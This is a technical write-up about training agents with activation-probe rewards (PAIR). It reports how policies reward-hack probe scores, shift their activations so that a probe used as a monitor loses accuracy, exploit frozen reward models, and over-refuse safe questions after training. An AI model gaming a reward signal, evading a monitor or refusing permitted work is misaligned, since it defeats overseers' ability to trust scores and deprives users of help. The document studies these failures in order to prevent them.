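| Source of the training score | Harmfulness of answers | Safe questions answered | AUROC of the original probe |
|---|---|---|---|
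| Before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Current policy, with gradient | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Current policy, without gradient | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

The version with the gradient also used a different kind of probe, but the AUROC stayed at 0.84–0.86 when the researchers used that probe as an ordinary reward. For monitoring, keeping the gradient out of the score therefore seems to matter more than freezing the model.

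The model still behaved poorly under both methods. It refused safe questions more often, and long training with the frozen copy made its answers much less useful, though they received good scores.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that activations in single-answer tasks could shift enough to weaken a probe even when no gradient passes through the probe. In the same tasks, a scorer's accuracy before training poorly predicted its usefulness during training.

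### How closely these experiments resemble PAIR

None of these experiments reproduces PAIR's combination of many turns, a changing reader and no outcome reward:

| Experiment | Many turns? | Model whose activations the probe reads | Outcome in the reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | No | Recent version of the policy | No |
| Prasad and colleagues | No, a long answer and separate fixes | Frozen starting model | No |
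| *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* | Yes, robot actions | Fixed robot policy | No |
| Fel and colleagues, number puzzles | Yes, tool calls | Current policy or a larger frozen model | Yes |
| Fel and colleagues, harmful requests | No | Current policy or a frozen copy | No |
| PAIR | Yes, tool calls | Current policy | No |

The number-puzzle experiment is the closest comparison, but its probe detects one clearly defined action. PAIR has to estimate whether any kind of turn is correct, which leaves more room for error. Each output also becomes part of later prefixes, so it can affect later turns' scores as well as its own.

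Kim and colleagues' last-token probe ranked GTA turns well, but the agent trained with it performed poorly. Reward hacking could explain this result, but so could chance or penalties for repair turns.

A developer could separate the effects of changed behaviour and changed activations on the score by running the original model over the trained agent's text and applying the same probes. Suppose the average PAIR score rises from 0.50 to 0.75 during training, and the original model gives an average of 0.62 on the trained agent's text. The agent's new behaviour then accounts for 0.12 of the rise and its changed activations for the other 0.13. The developer could label a sample of the new turns to see how much of the 0.12 is real improvement.

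### Reading PAIR's scores from the starting model

A frozen reader would remove the second source of error, and PAIR could use the starting model as one with little extra computation or memory. GRPO's drift penalty already requires running that model over the agent's text, so the software could collect the hidden states during that pass. Attention weights would still need the slower computation described earlier. LoRA makes a second full copy of the model unnecessary, because switching off the added weights restores the original.

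But freezing the reader does not stop the agent from producing text that the reader scores incorrectly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes early experiments in which agents exploited frozen reward models, and recommends updating them with new feedback during training.

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), the policy began exploiting the confidence score after about 100 updates when a frozen copy of the starting model supplied it. Training stayed stable when the current policy supplied the score, so freezing is not always safer. The experiment used output probabilities for single answers, however, so it doesn't show which reader would suit PAIR.

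### Keeping the verified outcome in the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy also multiplied the probe's score by the checker's result. A wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1, however high its probe score. Training no longer collapsed, and 61.1% of the model's first answers were correct, compared with 58.3% under the outcome reward alone. This gain was not statistically significant in their more cautious analysis, so the method's main benefit was preventing the collapse.

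For PAIR, multiplying each turn's score by the outcome would remove much of the benefit of scoring turns. In the earlier example from Yusuf Rossi's task, the order lookup scored 0.83 and the premature exchange scored 0.19. If the attempt fails, the outcome is 0 and both rewards become 0, so the agent would again learn nothing from a group of four failures.

Giving failures a value of 0.1 would preserve the difference, but GRPO could undo the protection. If all four attempts fail, each reward is a tenth of its probe score, and dividing by the standard deviation produces the same advantages as the probe scores alone. Yeung and Ramaswamy avoided this problem because their training method does not divide by the standard deviation.

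Adding the outcome to the turn scores keeps the information from failed attempts but doesn't firmly limit the turn scores' influence. If PAIR gives each of ten turns a reward close to 1, their sum can outweigh an outcome reward of 1. The turn scores would need a small weight, as they had in most of the methods based on the agent's predictions.

### Using the score only as a baseline

A developer can also use the score to predict the outcome and subtract this prediction from the actual result. Let $b$ be a baseline that doesn't depend on the output $y$ chosen at prefix $p$. On average, subtracting it changes nothing:

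$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid p)\big] = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid p) = 0$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A poor baseline makes training noisier but does not train the agent to raise the score. Yeung and Ramaswamy propose this method without testing it. POISE, described earlier, uses a similar baseline successfully for whole answers.

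PAIR's score for a turn depends on that turn's output, so it cannot serve as the turn's baseline. A new probe could instead predict success from the prefix. But a failed attempt has a reward of 0, so subtracting a positive prediction gives every turn in it negative credit. Even a good lookup would be wrongly penalized, though a lower prediction would make the penalty smaller.

### Refitting the probe and limiting updates

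If only the activations have changed, the developer can refit the probe by running the current model over old labelled turns. If the agent has also learned new kinds of mistake, the developer needs to label examples of them before refitting.

Refitting PAIR's second stage did not help on GTA, but it might help over longer training. Refitting with new labels would give up PAIR's advantage of needing labels only once.

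PAIR mainly limits how far the agent moves, using a small learning rate and a drift penalty over 500 updates. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts updates to directions typical of training without reward hacking. In mathematics experiments, this delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved performance. Both approaches can delay reward hacking, but neither corrects the errors in the score.

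In PAIR, three of nine runs peaked at the first of ten checkpoints and none peaked at the last, which is a slight hint of decline. If every checkpoint were equally likely to be best, three or more runs would peak at the first checkpoint about 5% of the time, and none would peak at the last about 39% of the time. Noise could therefore explain the pattern, but the pattern gives no reason to assume that longer training would be safe.

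### When the same score is also a monitor

Developers may want to use probes to watch an agent for mistakes after training. If they trained the agent to raise a probe's score, a high score from that probe is weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well. The score may be high because the agent improved, because its activations changed, or because it now produces turns that the probe scores incorrectly.

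How serious this is varies between experiments. In the number puzzles, the original probe became almost useless when the gradient passed through its score, while Goodfire's reward probes still selected good corrections after training. Fel and colleagues tested their probes on text the model had written before training. This test shows whether the probes can still read the changed activations, but not whether they recognise new kinds of mistake.

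A developer using PAIR should therefore keep a separate monitor that is not used in training and test it regularly on newly labelled turns from the current agent. A second probe on the same activations could share the first one's errors, so some checks should use the results of the agent's actions.
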